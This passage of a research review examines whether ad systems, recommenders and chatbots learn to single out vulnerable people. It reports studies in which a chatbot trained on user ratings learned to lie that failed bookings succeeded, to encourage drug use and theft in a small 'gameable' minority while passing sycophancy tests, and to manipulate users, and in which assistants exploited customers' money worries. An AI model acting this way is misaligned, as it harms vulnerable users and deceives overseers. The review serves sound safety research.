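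Overall similarity is an imprecise measure because the 400 numbers reflect everything a person tweets about. Two depressed users may be far apart because one tweets about football and the other about politics. If the embedding encoded depression along a single direction, that direction would hardly affect the similarity between two users, but a probe could still detect it.

The second half of the experiment supports this explanation. Amir and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the diagnosis from the embeddings. A linear classifier did no better than one that used a list of the words in each user's tweets. But a network that first learned to compress each embedding's 400 numbers into 25 or fewer relevant ones did better than all the alternatives. So the embeddings contained more information about the diagnosis than their overall similarity suggested, although extracting it required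 labelled examples.

Amir and colleagues' embeddings may have partly captured users' talk about their illness. Weerasinghe and colleagues found that, even after the original announcement was removed, 24% of the depressed users in this collection had other tweets containing the phrase "diagnosed with depression", and Amir and colleagues had not filtered such tweets out. An embedding trained on purchases would not have access to such statements.

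A recent study of phone use avoids that problem. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety*, recorded two weeks of movement, ambient light, screen time and app use from 95 South Korean adults. They trained an autoencoder, a type of neural network, to compress each week of a person's records from 140 numbers to 15 and then reconstruct the original records from those 15. The autoencoder received no information about symptoms.

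Clinicians rated each participant's depression at the start and end of the two weeks. When Kim and colleagues grouped the compressed records by similarity, people with regular, mostly daytime phone use had improved more than people with low and irregular use. A second model used the compressed records, along with the person's age, sex and initial depression score, to predict whether that score would rise, fall or stay the same. It achieved an AUC of 0.74 but performed much worse without the initial score. A platform would not normally have a clinician's rating, so an advertising model would have to make predictions without it.

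Medical scans can contain information that people can't see in them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained image models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. The models did this accurately, although radiologists cannot, and differences in body mass or disease did not explain the result. Because the models were trained to predict race, this is evidence that the scans contain information about it. Song and Shmatikov's face classifier, which was trained to recognise gender, is a better example of a network that encodes race without being trained to. But the X-ray result shows why an engineer can't rule out a trace of depression in a click log just by looking through it.

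Experiments on recommenders themselves have examined other traits, such as gender (Ganhör and colleagues) and life events (Kozaczuk and colleagues). No company seems to have published a similar test for depression, mania or gambling addiction. A recommender that encodes age and gender would already hold some information about depression, since those two traits alone gave a correlation of 0.25 with depression scores in *Head versus heart*. An investigator would therefore have to show that the embedding predicts the condition better than age and gender do. Even that result would not show whether the recommender uses this information.

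## Experiments on live advertising systems

Outsiders can't inspect the models that choose advertisements on Google or Facebook, but they can buy an advertisement and see who receives it. Researchers have run experiments this way, changing one thing that the advertiser controls, such as the picture or the conversion signal, and measuring how the audience changes. One of these experiments dealt with an illness, and others with gender, race and age.

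### Training Google's ad system to find likely cancer patients

Yom-Tov (2018), in *Screening for cancer using a learning Internet advertising system*, tested whether an ordinary customer could get Google's ad system to find people who probably had lung, breast or colon cancer. The ads ran from 16 May to 12 June 2018 and appeared when people searched for phrases such as "signs of" one of these cancers. They offered help deciding whether to see a doctor. A click led to a questionnaire based on the criteria British GPs use to decide whether a patient needs to see a cancer specialist within two weeks.

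Google received a conversion signal whenever a consenting user scored high. The $15 daily budget was too small to reach everyone who typed these phrases, so the system had to select among them.

Over the four weeks, 70,586 people saw the advertisements, 6,484 clicked, 2,917 began the questionnaire and 1,049 completed it. The conversion rate rose from almost nothing to an average of 11% in the last ten days. Meanwhile, the number of people who saw the advertisements stayed at roughly 2,700 a day, and the share who clicked stayed at about 10% after the first ten days. Yom-Tov concluded that the system had learned to pick out people who were likely to score high.

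It isn't clear what the 11% is a percentage of. The preprint's abstract refers to people who completed the questionnaire, but its results section refers to people who clicked. The abstract of the journal version, *Screening for Cancer Using a Learning Internet Advertising System* (2020), gives 11% "of people selected for showing of targeted campaign ads". That can't be literally true, because about 26,800 people saw the advertisements in the last ten days, and 11% of them would be more than 2,900 high scorers, almost three times the number who completed the questionnaire in the whole campaign.

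The figure could be a percentage of those who clicked, but that is unlikely because it would mean about 295 people scored high in ten days. At the campaign's average completion rate, only about 430 people would have finished the questionnaire in that time, so two-thirds of them would have had to score high. *This ad may save your life*, a blog post on Yom-Tov's website, gives the most plausible version, that about one in ten people who completed the questionnaire probably had cancer, up from under 1% at the start.

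If so, the last ten days produced about 50 high scorers and the whole campaign at most about 115. The system could hardly have built a feature for cancer from so few examples. It more likely found a useful combination of data that Google had already recorded or computed about its users.

### The separate study on Bing

Yom-Tov also ran the advertisements on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in the winter of 2017–18. As a Microsoft researcher, he had access to Bing users' past searches, so he could test directly whether those searches contained information about the questionnaire score. Of the 681 people who completed a questionnaire, 308 had consented and had at least two weeks of recorded searches.

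A model used age, gender and up to three months of each person's searches to predict who would score high. From the searches, it counted mentions of 195 medical symptoms, as well as words and word pairs that at least 5% of participants had used. The preprint reports an AUC of 0.64 in its abstract and 0.66 in its text. Separate models for each cancer had AUCs of 0.74 for colon, 0.56 for lung and 0.50 for breast.

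Some of the most informative words were medical, such as "remedies", "colon" and "pain". Others had no obvious connection with cancer, such as "boots", "college" and "movie", and Yom-Tov suspected that they reflected particular demographics or behaviours. None concerned treatment, so the participants probably hadn't already received a diagnosis.

The two studies' results for breast cancer are hard to reconcile. Its final conversion rate on Google was 11%, compared with 9% for each of the other cancers, but it was the one cancer the Bing model couldn't predict at all. The Bing sample may have been too small to detect a signal, or Google's system may have relied on something other than past searches.

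### What else could have raised the conversion rate

Age is one candidate. Cancer Research UK's *CRUK summary of NICE cancer recognition and referral guidelines (NG12)* (2024) lists different actions for a breast lump depending on whether the patient is under 30. If the 2018 questionnaire used a similar age cut-off, the system could have raised the share of high scores just by showing the advertisements to older people.

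Differences between countries could also explain the result. The advertisements ran in at least 40 countries, and people clicked on them more often where life expectancy was lower. If the system shifted the budget towards countries where people see a doctor late, more of those who completed the questionnaire would have had serious symptoms, even if the system had learned nothing about any individual's health.

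A control campaign could have helped separate learning from other changes. It would have run the same advertisements at the same time and on the same budget, but sent a conversion signal for every completed questionnaire, whatever the score. The difference between the two campaigns would then be the effect of rewarding high scores. Yom-Tov's preprint reports no such comparison, so part of the rise could be due to changes in who was searching.

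The Google campaign's low starting rate also needs an explanation. If fewer than 1% of the 308 people in the Bing study had scored high, there would have been at most three of them, hardly enough to train and test separate models for three cancers. The Bing participants probably scored high much more often, even though similar advertisements drew them. They were all in the United States, which may explain some of the difference. But the Google campaign may also have started with an unusually low rate, in which case some of the rise was a return to normal.

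Even if the system did learn, it learned what the advertiser had asked for, because the conversion signal was the illness score itself. This resembles the betting site that asks for heavy losers, where the signal is nearly the same as the condition. The campaign doesn't show that a system trained on clicks or ordinary sales would find people with cancer. Everyone who saw the advertisements had already searched for information about diagnosing cancer, which makes the task easier than finding patients in the general population. A high score is also only a reason to see a doctor, and Yom-Tov had no diagnoses to check the scores against.

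Even so, a general ad system can apparently learn to find likely patients from feedback alone. The advertiser had no health records and no special access to Google's data, and at $15 a day the campaign cost no more than about $420. An advertiser has little reason to care whether the system finds these people through age, country or a latent feature for illness.

Yom-Tov wanted to help the people he found, and the journal version reports that those whose symptoms suggested cancer later searched more for healthcare. Yom-Tov and Cherlow (2020) argue in *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* that clicking on a suitably worded advertisement should count as informed consent. However, the ad system selects people before they click, so someone who clicks on a betting site's advertisement hasn't agreed to let the system single them out for resembling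 previous heavy losers.

Yom-Tov and Cherlow also point out that platforms' rules on health advertising help prevent abuse. Those rules offer less protection if they cover only the advertisement, because an advertiser could pair an innocent-looking hotel offer with a conversion signal for gambling losses.

### Removing age and gender from the inputs

An advertiser can also give a platform examples before a campaign begins. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes a list of people, such as existing customers, and finds other users who share "common qualities" with them. After civil rights groups sued over discrimination in housing advertisements, Facebook agreed in 2019 to create a modified tool, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job advertisements. It did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school or postcode.

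Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether the change made audiences less skewed. They used public voter records to build lists of 10,000 people with a known mix of men and women. From each list they created one audience with the old tool and one with the new, and showed both the same advertisement for Google's search engine.

With a list of only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the advertisement through the old tool and 91.2% through the new one. With a list of only men, men made up over 99% and over 95% respectively. The results for age were similar. Removing gender from the inputs therefore barely changed the outcome, presumably because users' other behaviour contained enough information to replace it.

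Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an advertisement, so Sapiezynski and colleagues had to estimate it. They excluded everyone on a large list of white North Carolina voters from an audience and checked how much Facebook's estimate of the audience's size fell. In one case it fell from 397,000 to 360,000, so about 37,000 of the listed voters were in the audience. They did the same with a list of Black voters.

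The audience that the new tool built from Black voters included 62% of the large Black list and 12% of the white one. For the old tool, the figures were 61% and 16%. These estimates cover only people in the voter records, who were a small part of each audience. Sapiezynski and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

The researchers also imitated an employer looking for people similar to its current staff. They generated more than 12 million possible email addresses for Facebook staff, of which about 11,000 matched real users, and used these as the list for the new tool. The audience for their job advertisement was 88% male, compared with 54% for a list based on random phone numbers. Nearly half of the people who saw it were men aged 25 to 34.

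A casino could likewise upload a list of its most profitable guests. If many of them were addicted to gambling, the platform could find similar people even without a column for addiction in its data. The skew would probably be smaller than for gender, since studies have generally found that depression leaves much weaker traces in behaviour than gender does. The experiment doesn't show whether Facebook's model contained a single feature for gender or combined many habits that differ slightly between men and women.

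### Skewed delivery without skewed targeting

In these experiments the advertiser supplied a signal or a list that already pointed to the group. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested what Facebook's system would do without either. They ran advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and varied only the content. Most were optimised for clicks.

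An advertisement for bodybuilding reached an audience more than 75% male, and one for cosmetics reached an audience more than 90% female. The picture accounted for most of the difference. When Ali and colleagues swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

This suggested that the system reacted to the picture rather than to users' responses. To test this, Ali and colleagues made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while the file still contained the image. The invisible pictures produced almost the same skew as the visible ones. When the ads targeted all American adults, men made up roughly 60% of those shown the stereotypically masculine pictures and 45% of those shown the feminine ones. Facebook's software evidently classified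 the pictures automatically and used the result to choose an audience.

The same thing happened with job advertisements:

| Job advertised | Audience in the most skewed case |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi company | 75% Black |

Ali and colleagues again used North Carolina voter records to measure race. They targeted white voters in some regions and Black voters in others, so they could work out the racial make-up of the audience that saw the ads from Facebook's figures for each region.

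All the advertisements competed for the same people at the same time, so rival advertisers' bids can't explain why one job reached mostly men and another mostly women. The experiment is closer to the casino case than Yom-Tov's campaign is, because nobody asked for men or for white users and the system was optimising for clicks. But Facebook users report their gender, so the system could have used it directly. Facebook had also offered advertisers "ethnic affinity" categories, which suggests that it already had an approximate label for race. The experiment shows that optimisation can sort people by group without an instruction to do so, but not that the model had to discover the groups itself.

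Ad prices can also skew who sees an ad. When Ali and colleagues varied only the daily budget, from $1 to $50, the audience went from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. This is probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women, so a small budget wins more auctions for men. A similar effect could complicate any audit for mania. If few advertisers bid at 4 a.m., a casino with a small budget might reach many sleepless people because ads cost less at that hour, even if the model's predictions did not depend on their sleeplessness.

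### Who sees gambling, weight-loss and deceptive advertisements

When researchers run their own advertisements, they can learn what a system can do, but not what people normally see. For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), Ali, Goetzen and colleagues recruited a panel of American Facebook users and recorded the advertisements that appeared in each person's desktop browser for three months. They analyzed 32,587 advertisements shown to 132 people, which they and trained assistants sorted into categories by hand.

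The researchers classed four kinds of advertisement as problematic because participants disliked them more often than ordinary ones: deceptive offers, clickbait, content that Facebook's rules appeared to prohibit, and sensitive subjects. The sensitive subjects included loans and credit cards, with gambling, weight loss, alcohol and online prescriptions for mental health conditions in a separate group.

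On average, 12% of the advertisements a participant saw were problematic, but some participants saw far more. Of the 132 participants, 36 received 80% of all showings of deceptive advertisements. After adjusting for gender, race and education, the share of problematic advertisements was 5.1 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger ones.

Such a difference could arise because advertisers target older people or because Facebook's system selects them. To separate the two, Ali and colleagues collected Facebook's explanation to users of why they were seeing each advertisement. For 21% of the advertisements, the advertiser had kept the default setting, which makes every adult in the United States eligible. Any skew in who saw these advertisements can't come from the advertiser's choice of target audience.

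In that subset, the share of problematic advertisements was still 7.7 percentage points higher for older participants, and the share of clickbait was 4.1 points higher. Hispanic participants saw a share of deceptive advertisements that was 2.8 points higher, but there was no significant difference when all advertisements were included. That finding needs confirmation, since only 16 participants were Hispanic and it was one of dozens of comparisons.

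Ali and colleagues also concluded that Black participants saw more clickbait only because advertisers targeted them, but their numbers don't support this very well. The difference was 1.3 percentage points among all advertisements and 1.1 points among those with default targeting. The second estimate wasn't statistically significant, but it was almost as large and came from much less data, so the platform may have contributed just as much.

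The default setting also doesn't completely isolate the effect of the platform's predictions. Ali and colleagues couldn't see how much each advertiser was paying, and the 2019 experiments had shown that budget alone can change who sees an advertisement. An advertiser can also influence the audience through the picture. A company that wants older customers can leave the target audience at "all adults", use a photograph of a retired couple, and rely on the system to show the advertisement to older people.

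Advertisers of gambling, weight loss and the other subjects in that group seem to have been more selective. The median target audience for their advertisements was about 50 million people, compared with 118 million for ordinary advertisements. As many as a quarter of their advertisements used Lookalike Audiences, where the advertiser supplies examples and Facebook decides who resembles them, so the advertiser's targeting can't be fully separated from Facebook's optimisation.

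Ali and colleagues found no significant difference by age, gender, race or education in who saw this group of advertisements, either overall or among those with default targeting. But the group contained only 631 advertisements, fewer than five per participant. If a fifth of them had default targeting, there was about one per participant, too few to rule out a skew.

The panel also can't show whether gambling advertisements reach people addicted to gambling, because Ali and colleagues didn't record which participants were addicted. Comparing age groups wouldn't reveal whether addicted people saw different advertisements from non-addicted people of the same age. A direct test would need participants whom clinicians had assessed for gambling addiction, and many more gambling advertisements with default targeting than this panel received.

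## Training experiments with simulated users

In experiments with simulated users, researchers can choose which users are vulnerable and what the model is trained to do. On a live platform, they can't choose the training objective and rarely know who is vulnerable. They write the rules for how the simulated users react, train a system on the chosen objective, and compare its behaviour before and after training. But the simulated users behave only as the researchers programmed them to.

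### Recommenders that change their users

Early experiments of this kind dealt with recommenders that change what their users want. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) considered a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. A model trained to predict only the next click should have no incentive to make users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this still holds when developers add a second layer of training.

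The second layer was population-based training, which trains many copies of a model at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learns only from the current step, but a copy that has made its users more predictable will do well in the next comparison, and the method will then duplicate it.

In a simplified test, a system could give up half a point now to gain one point on the next step. Systems trained to maximize only the current step's reward almost never made this trade, as intended. With population-based training and many copies, they often did. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, failed the test in three of five runs even without population-based training.

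Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. Showing a user an article raised that user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. Population-based training produced more accurate click predictions, but users' interests also drifted further from where they started. The mix of users also changed faster and usually ended up as a single type. The extra drift appeared only in models that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly.

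The researchers built the simulation so that some drift was certain, but they found that the selection step increased it. Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a feed and keep the one with the best figures, so training a model only on the next click may offer less protection than it seems to.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a recommender trained for the user's next choice with one trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from anyone who acquired those tastes.

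The long-term recommender pushed users into that region. Carroll and colleagues scored its recommendations by the tastes users had at the time, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations:

| Tastes used for scoring | Trained for the next choice | Trained for the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 |
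| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-term system produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had no value by users' original standards. When the researchers added the other two scores to its objective, engagement fell to 5.28 and the score by original tastes rose to 6.21. The recommender trained for the next choice also shifted users' tastes, though less. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which the long-term system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, so the experiment can't show how often this happens on real platforms.

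Both experiments concern control incentives, where a system gains by changing its users. Neither included a vulnerable minority, but the casino example depends on a system that treats most people normally and a few differently.

### Training a chatbot on simulated ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for this behaviour in a chatbot. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already been through safety training, to earn a thumbs-up from users. Chatbot companies get such ratings for free, and some already train on them.

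Before training, another language model wrote thousands of opening messages from imaginary users, some with background notes about the user. In each round, the chatbot answered a sample of these messages, and a language model playing the user rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to give more answers like the first group and fewer like the second, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

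The experiments used four settings: therapy, ticket booking, advice about risky actions, and political questions. At first, all the simulated users were "gameable", Williams and colleagues' term for users who could give a harmful answer a good rating. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users disliked errors and couldn't see them. In the therapy setting, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets asked about stealing medication from work to pay for more tickets, and the chatbot praised her plan.

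Not everyone in therapy would reward such advice, so the researchers split the therapy users into two groups. Background notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The researchers also gave the model that produced the ratings different instructions for each group. For overspending, they told it that gameable users wanted the chatbot to approve of the spending and that other users wanted the chatbot to advise against it. The chatbot saw the background notes but not these instructions.

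Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them. It treated the other 98% much as it had before training.

A controlled comparison shows that the chatbot's advice depended on the character traits in the notes about the user. Williams and colleagues gave a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users the same message each time and changed only those traits. In the message, a restaurant owner addicted to methamphetamine, exhausted after three days clean, asks whether a small dose would help him get through the week. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the therapist's guidance, the chatbot encouraged him to take the drug. When they described him as willing to examine how addiction affected his family, it suggested exercise and meditation.

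Since nothing else differed, the traits caused the change in advice. This is direct evidence that the chatbot used information about the traits, which a probe alone can't provide. It also implies that the chatbot's internal state carried that information, although it doesn't show in what form. If the users had been real, this would count as exploitation, because the user's dependence gets the advice a better rating, and the advice harms him.

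### Why the split earns the best ratings

An example with invented ratings shows why training favours this split. Suppose gameable users give harmful encouragement a 9 and sensible advice a 3, while everyone else does the opposite. If 2% of users are gameable, the average ratings are:

| What the chatbot does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 8.88 |
| Encourages everyone | 3.12 |
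| Encourages only gameable users | 9.00 |

Once the chatbot can tell the groups apart, it can please one without displeasing the other, which earns higher ratings than any policy that treats them alike. It doesn't have to change anyone to earn those ratings, so a response incentive is enough. The therapy conversations ended after a single answer, so the chatbot couldn't gain later ratings by making a user more dependent.

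The split raises the average by only 0.12 points, which a developer could easily overlook. But training adjusts how the chatbot answers particular kinds of message, and the gain is six points for messages from gameable users. The selection of extreme ratings may also help. If it ranks all users together, as in the pseudocode Williams and colleagues published, gameable users who receive sensible advice will be near the bottom. The thumbs-down examples are only the lowest 6.25% of conversations, so gameable users could supply almost a third of them despite making up 2% of conversations.

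The chatbot can only follow this policy if it can reliably recognise gameable users. Let q be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the chatbot has read. With the invented ratings, encouragement gets an average rating of 3 + 6q and sensible advice gets 9 − 6q, so encouragement is rated higher only when q is above one half. If 2% of users are gameable, a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users to raise q above one half.

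A note that calls the user gullible easily passes this test, but behaviour is usually a weaker clue. In the casino example, night activity was 12 times as common among manic users and raised the probability of mania to about 20%. A chatbot with only that clue would get its best ratings by giving everyone sensible advice. Night activity combined with a sudden rise in spending raised the probability to 75%, which would be enough to pass the test.

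An ad system can act on much weaker evidence than the chatbot can. The chatbot loses six points when it encourages the wrong person, while a casino loses a fraction of a cent when it mistakenly shows an ad to a night-shift worker. The chatbot experiment therefore understates how readily an advertising model would act on a weak proxy, but it also makes vulnerable users much easier to identify than a click log would.

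### Changing the clue and the model

Describing a user as gullible comes close to telling the chatbot whom to exploit. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with other clues:

| What distinguished gameable users | Result |
|---|---|
| Favourite colour (red, where the others liked blue) | The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the original notes |
| Fairly clear hints in the user's message, with no notes | It also learned faster |
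| Faint hints in the message, with no notes | It struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but managed after two |
| Nothing in the opening message | It gave harmful answers to 75% of gameable users and 20% of others |

In the last version, the chatbot could identify gameable users only from their replies, and it often made mistakes. The original notes may have slowed learning because a safety-trained model is more careful with someone described as gullible.

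The colour result matters most for advertising. The chatbot exploited people who liked red, even though liking red is not a weakness, and it needed no concept of gullibility to do so. A recommender could presumably learn in the same way to treat people who are awake at 4 a.m. differently, without representing anything a psychiatrist would recognise as mania.

However, half the users in these versions were gameable, rather than 2%. At that rate, any clue that is more common among gameable users pushes q above one half. Faint clues that worked here might fail if gameable users were a small minority. Williams and colleagues also expect the error rates in the last version to change with the share of gameable users.

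They also trained three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased in all three. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to Llama, but all these models are small and old by the standards of 2026.

### Safety tests and countermeasures

A company would normally run safety tests before releasing such a chatbot. Williams and colleagues used two standard tests for sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and one for toxic language. One of the sycophancy tests measures whether a model's answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. The chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users was indistinguishable from the original on these tests.

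The tests missed the harm because their questions didn't contain the clue that triggers it. Tests on ordinary conversations could also miss it. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them. Even if the sample included two, their very bad answers would have little effect on an average with 98 good ones. An auditor would have to know which users to look at, as with an advertising model.

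The researchers then tried two ways of preventing the harm. They first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harmful answers in the therapy setting. They did improve the chatbot's scores on the safety tests, which made it look safer than it was.

In the second, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations before training and removed any that looked harmful. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was consistently best. In the therapy setting, the conversations that passed the filter were mostly harmless or borderline, but the chatbot trained on them still learned to give clearly harmful answers. It seems to have extrapolated from small differences in rating between borderline answers.

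In the booking setting, the filter changed the chatbot's deception from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to talking users out of booking. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll gives the example of a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival. The chatbot said that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. The filter often failed to classify such answers as harmful, even though it had information about the failed booking and instructions to look for hidden errors.

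These results suggest that removing one harmful behaviour doesn't help much while the ratings still reward others. Similarly, deleting one proxy from an ad system may hardly help if other proxies remain.

### The chatbot's written reasoning

Williams and colleagues also had the chatbot trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning in a scratchpad before answering, though they hadn't used one in training. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. For the restaurant owner, the chatbot wrote that it had a duty to help him feel worthy and hopeful, and that methamphetamine was the way to do so.

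They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", because reinforcement learning (RL) had rewarded the advice and the chatbot now produced arguments for it. To see how far it would go, they invented a user who had never taken the drug and added a note that thousands of doctors were certain it would kill him. Only one of 20 answers advised him not to take the drug. In another, the chatbot wrote that the doctors were wrong, and in a third it misread the note as saying that he would die if he didn't take the drug.

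In a more explicit piece of reasoning, about a user who had asked about a handbag that cost more than her monthly rent, the chatbot wrote that she was highly influenced by its opinions and that it would "use this to my advantage". In his talk, Carroll suggested that the model may in some sense already know which traits make a user vulnerable, since it can name them.

This would be strong evidence of intent if a person had written it, but Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion, because earlier studies found that a language model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its answer. They speculate that the chatbot may have learned to write justifications that persuade users and then started writing them in the scratchpad too.

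The prompt is another reason for caution. The chatbot's reasoning was vague before the researchers told it to keep questioning its goals until it reached "the root" of its motivation, a prompt they describe as very extreme. A language model given such an instruction will probably write down a motive whether or not anything like a motive caused its answer.

The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that training on ratings can teach a model to target a minority of users, but not whether the model does so through a single latent feature or many small associations. Evidence from the chatbot's internal state might help settle this, but they studied only its inputs and outputs. They didn't train a probe to look for a gullibility feature, or remove such a feature to see whether the harmful advice stopped.

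### Evidence from real users

No real person rated the chatbot's answers. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly releasing a chatbot and collecting ratings would be expensive and could be unethical in settings such as addiction. They argue that the result matters if even a small fraction of real people reward harmful answers. They also cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), in which training on human feedback taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

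Something similar happened on a much larger scale after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions.

OpenAI said the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and it acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Before the release, standard evaluations and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy.

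This partly answers the objection. Real ratings seem to have pushed a widely used model in the direction the simulations predicted, and the usual tests didn't detect the shift. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

It is also weak evidence of targeting, because the updated model seems to have been too agreeable with users in general, and OpenAI didn't compare vulnerable people with others in its account. OpenAI did report that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Such memory could supply the clues that Williams and colleagues put in their background notes.

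### Later experiments with hidden sales goals

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2% experiment with real users. A more recent study, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a chatbot needs special training to exploit vulnerable people. The study gave 15 existing language models the role of a company's customer assistant. It first asked each model to recommend one of two options, such as a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher, and then told the model to get the customer to take the other one.

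The customer's message came in two versions that differed by one sentence. For example, the customer wrote either that money was extremely tight or that it was not an issue. Jiang and colleagues measured how often the assistant used that sentence as a reason to take the company's option, and how much the sales goal raised this rate for each version. The difference between the two increases shows whether the goal made the assistant target vulnerable customers in particular.

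Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the company's option and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to do so. In the nine open-source models, the sales goal raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for the comparison group. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points. In one reply, the assistant advised the customer to take the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

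The instruction behind these figures specified which option to sell but didn't mention the customer's weaknesses. The company was deliberately pushing the voucher, but it hadn't asked the assistant to exploit anyone's money problems. Unlike the model in the casino example, these assistants could read about the vulnerability in plain words, and they had presumably learned from human writing how to use money worries in a sales pitch.

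The results varied by vulnerability and by model. The open-source assistants were less likely to exploit customers who said they knew little about the subject than those who said they knew a lot. GPT-5.4-mini was less likely to use a customer's finances to push a sale when money was tight, and GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. So a sales goal doesn't always lead to exploitation, although the study doesn't show what made these two models different.

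Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote, not what customers did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tested AI influence on real people's decisions about public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. As Jiang and colleagues summarise it, the study had 10,101 participants and found that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds. The rates of harmful answers in the simulations may therefore be a poor guide to how many people would be harmed.

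Jiang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2026), in which GPT-4o advised people while pursuing a hidden objective. The odds that a participant chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. This supports a central assumption of the simulations, that people can give good ratings to advice that harms them.

Such advice can be hard to trace back to a company's instructions. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers that identified exploitative sales pitches from the reply alone with 79% accuracy. But when the company had told the assistant to hide its goal and sound neutral, the classifiers were much worse at telling whether a pitch came from a company goal or from the model's own tendencies. Two people who tried the same task on 50 such replies were right 56% and 66% of the time.

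## What company documents, court cases and outside tests show about deployed systems

Researchers who buy advertisements can see who receives them, but not what the company knows about those people or what its staff have noticed. Leaked documents and lawsuits sometimes reveal some of this.

### Instagram and teenagers who feel bad about their bodies

Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (October 2025) describes an internal study by Meta, Instagram's owner. Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers whether Instagram made them feel bad about their bodies, and compared the answers with the posts those teenagers had seen. "Eating disorder adjacent" content made up 10.5% of the posts seen by the 223 who often felt bad, and 3.3% of those seen by the others. The category included posts that prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, judged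 people's body types, or dealt with disordered eating.

The 223 teenagers made up 19% of the sample and, if all the teenagers saw the same number of posts, received 43% of this content. Meta's researchers cautioned that they had found a correlation and couldn't tell what caused it. The company replied that the study showed its commitment to understanding young people's experiences and making its products safer.

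One possible explanation is that the teenagers went looking for these posts. A girl who is already unhappy with her body might follow fitness models and search for diets, and Instagram would show her more of both. Another is that the posts made them unhappy with their bodies. A girl whose friends happen to share many such pictures might start comparing herself with the people in them.

The ranking may also have responded to how she felt. Suppose she never searches for diets, but when she feels low she looks at pictures of thin people for two seconds longer than usual. A model trained to predict viewing time would learn to show her more of them. If those pictures made her feel worse, she might look at the next ones for even longer, so all three explanations could be true of the same girl.

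The survey question makes them harder to separate because it covered only bad feelings that the teenagers blamed on Instagram. A teenager who disliked her body for other reasons could have answered no and ended up in the comparison group.

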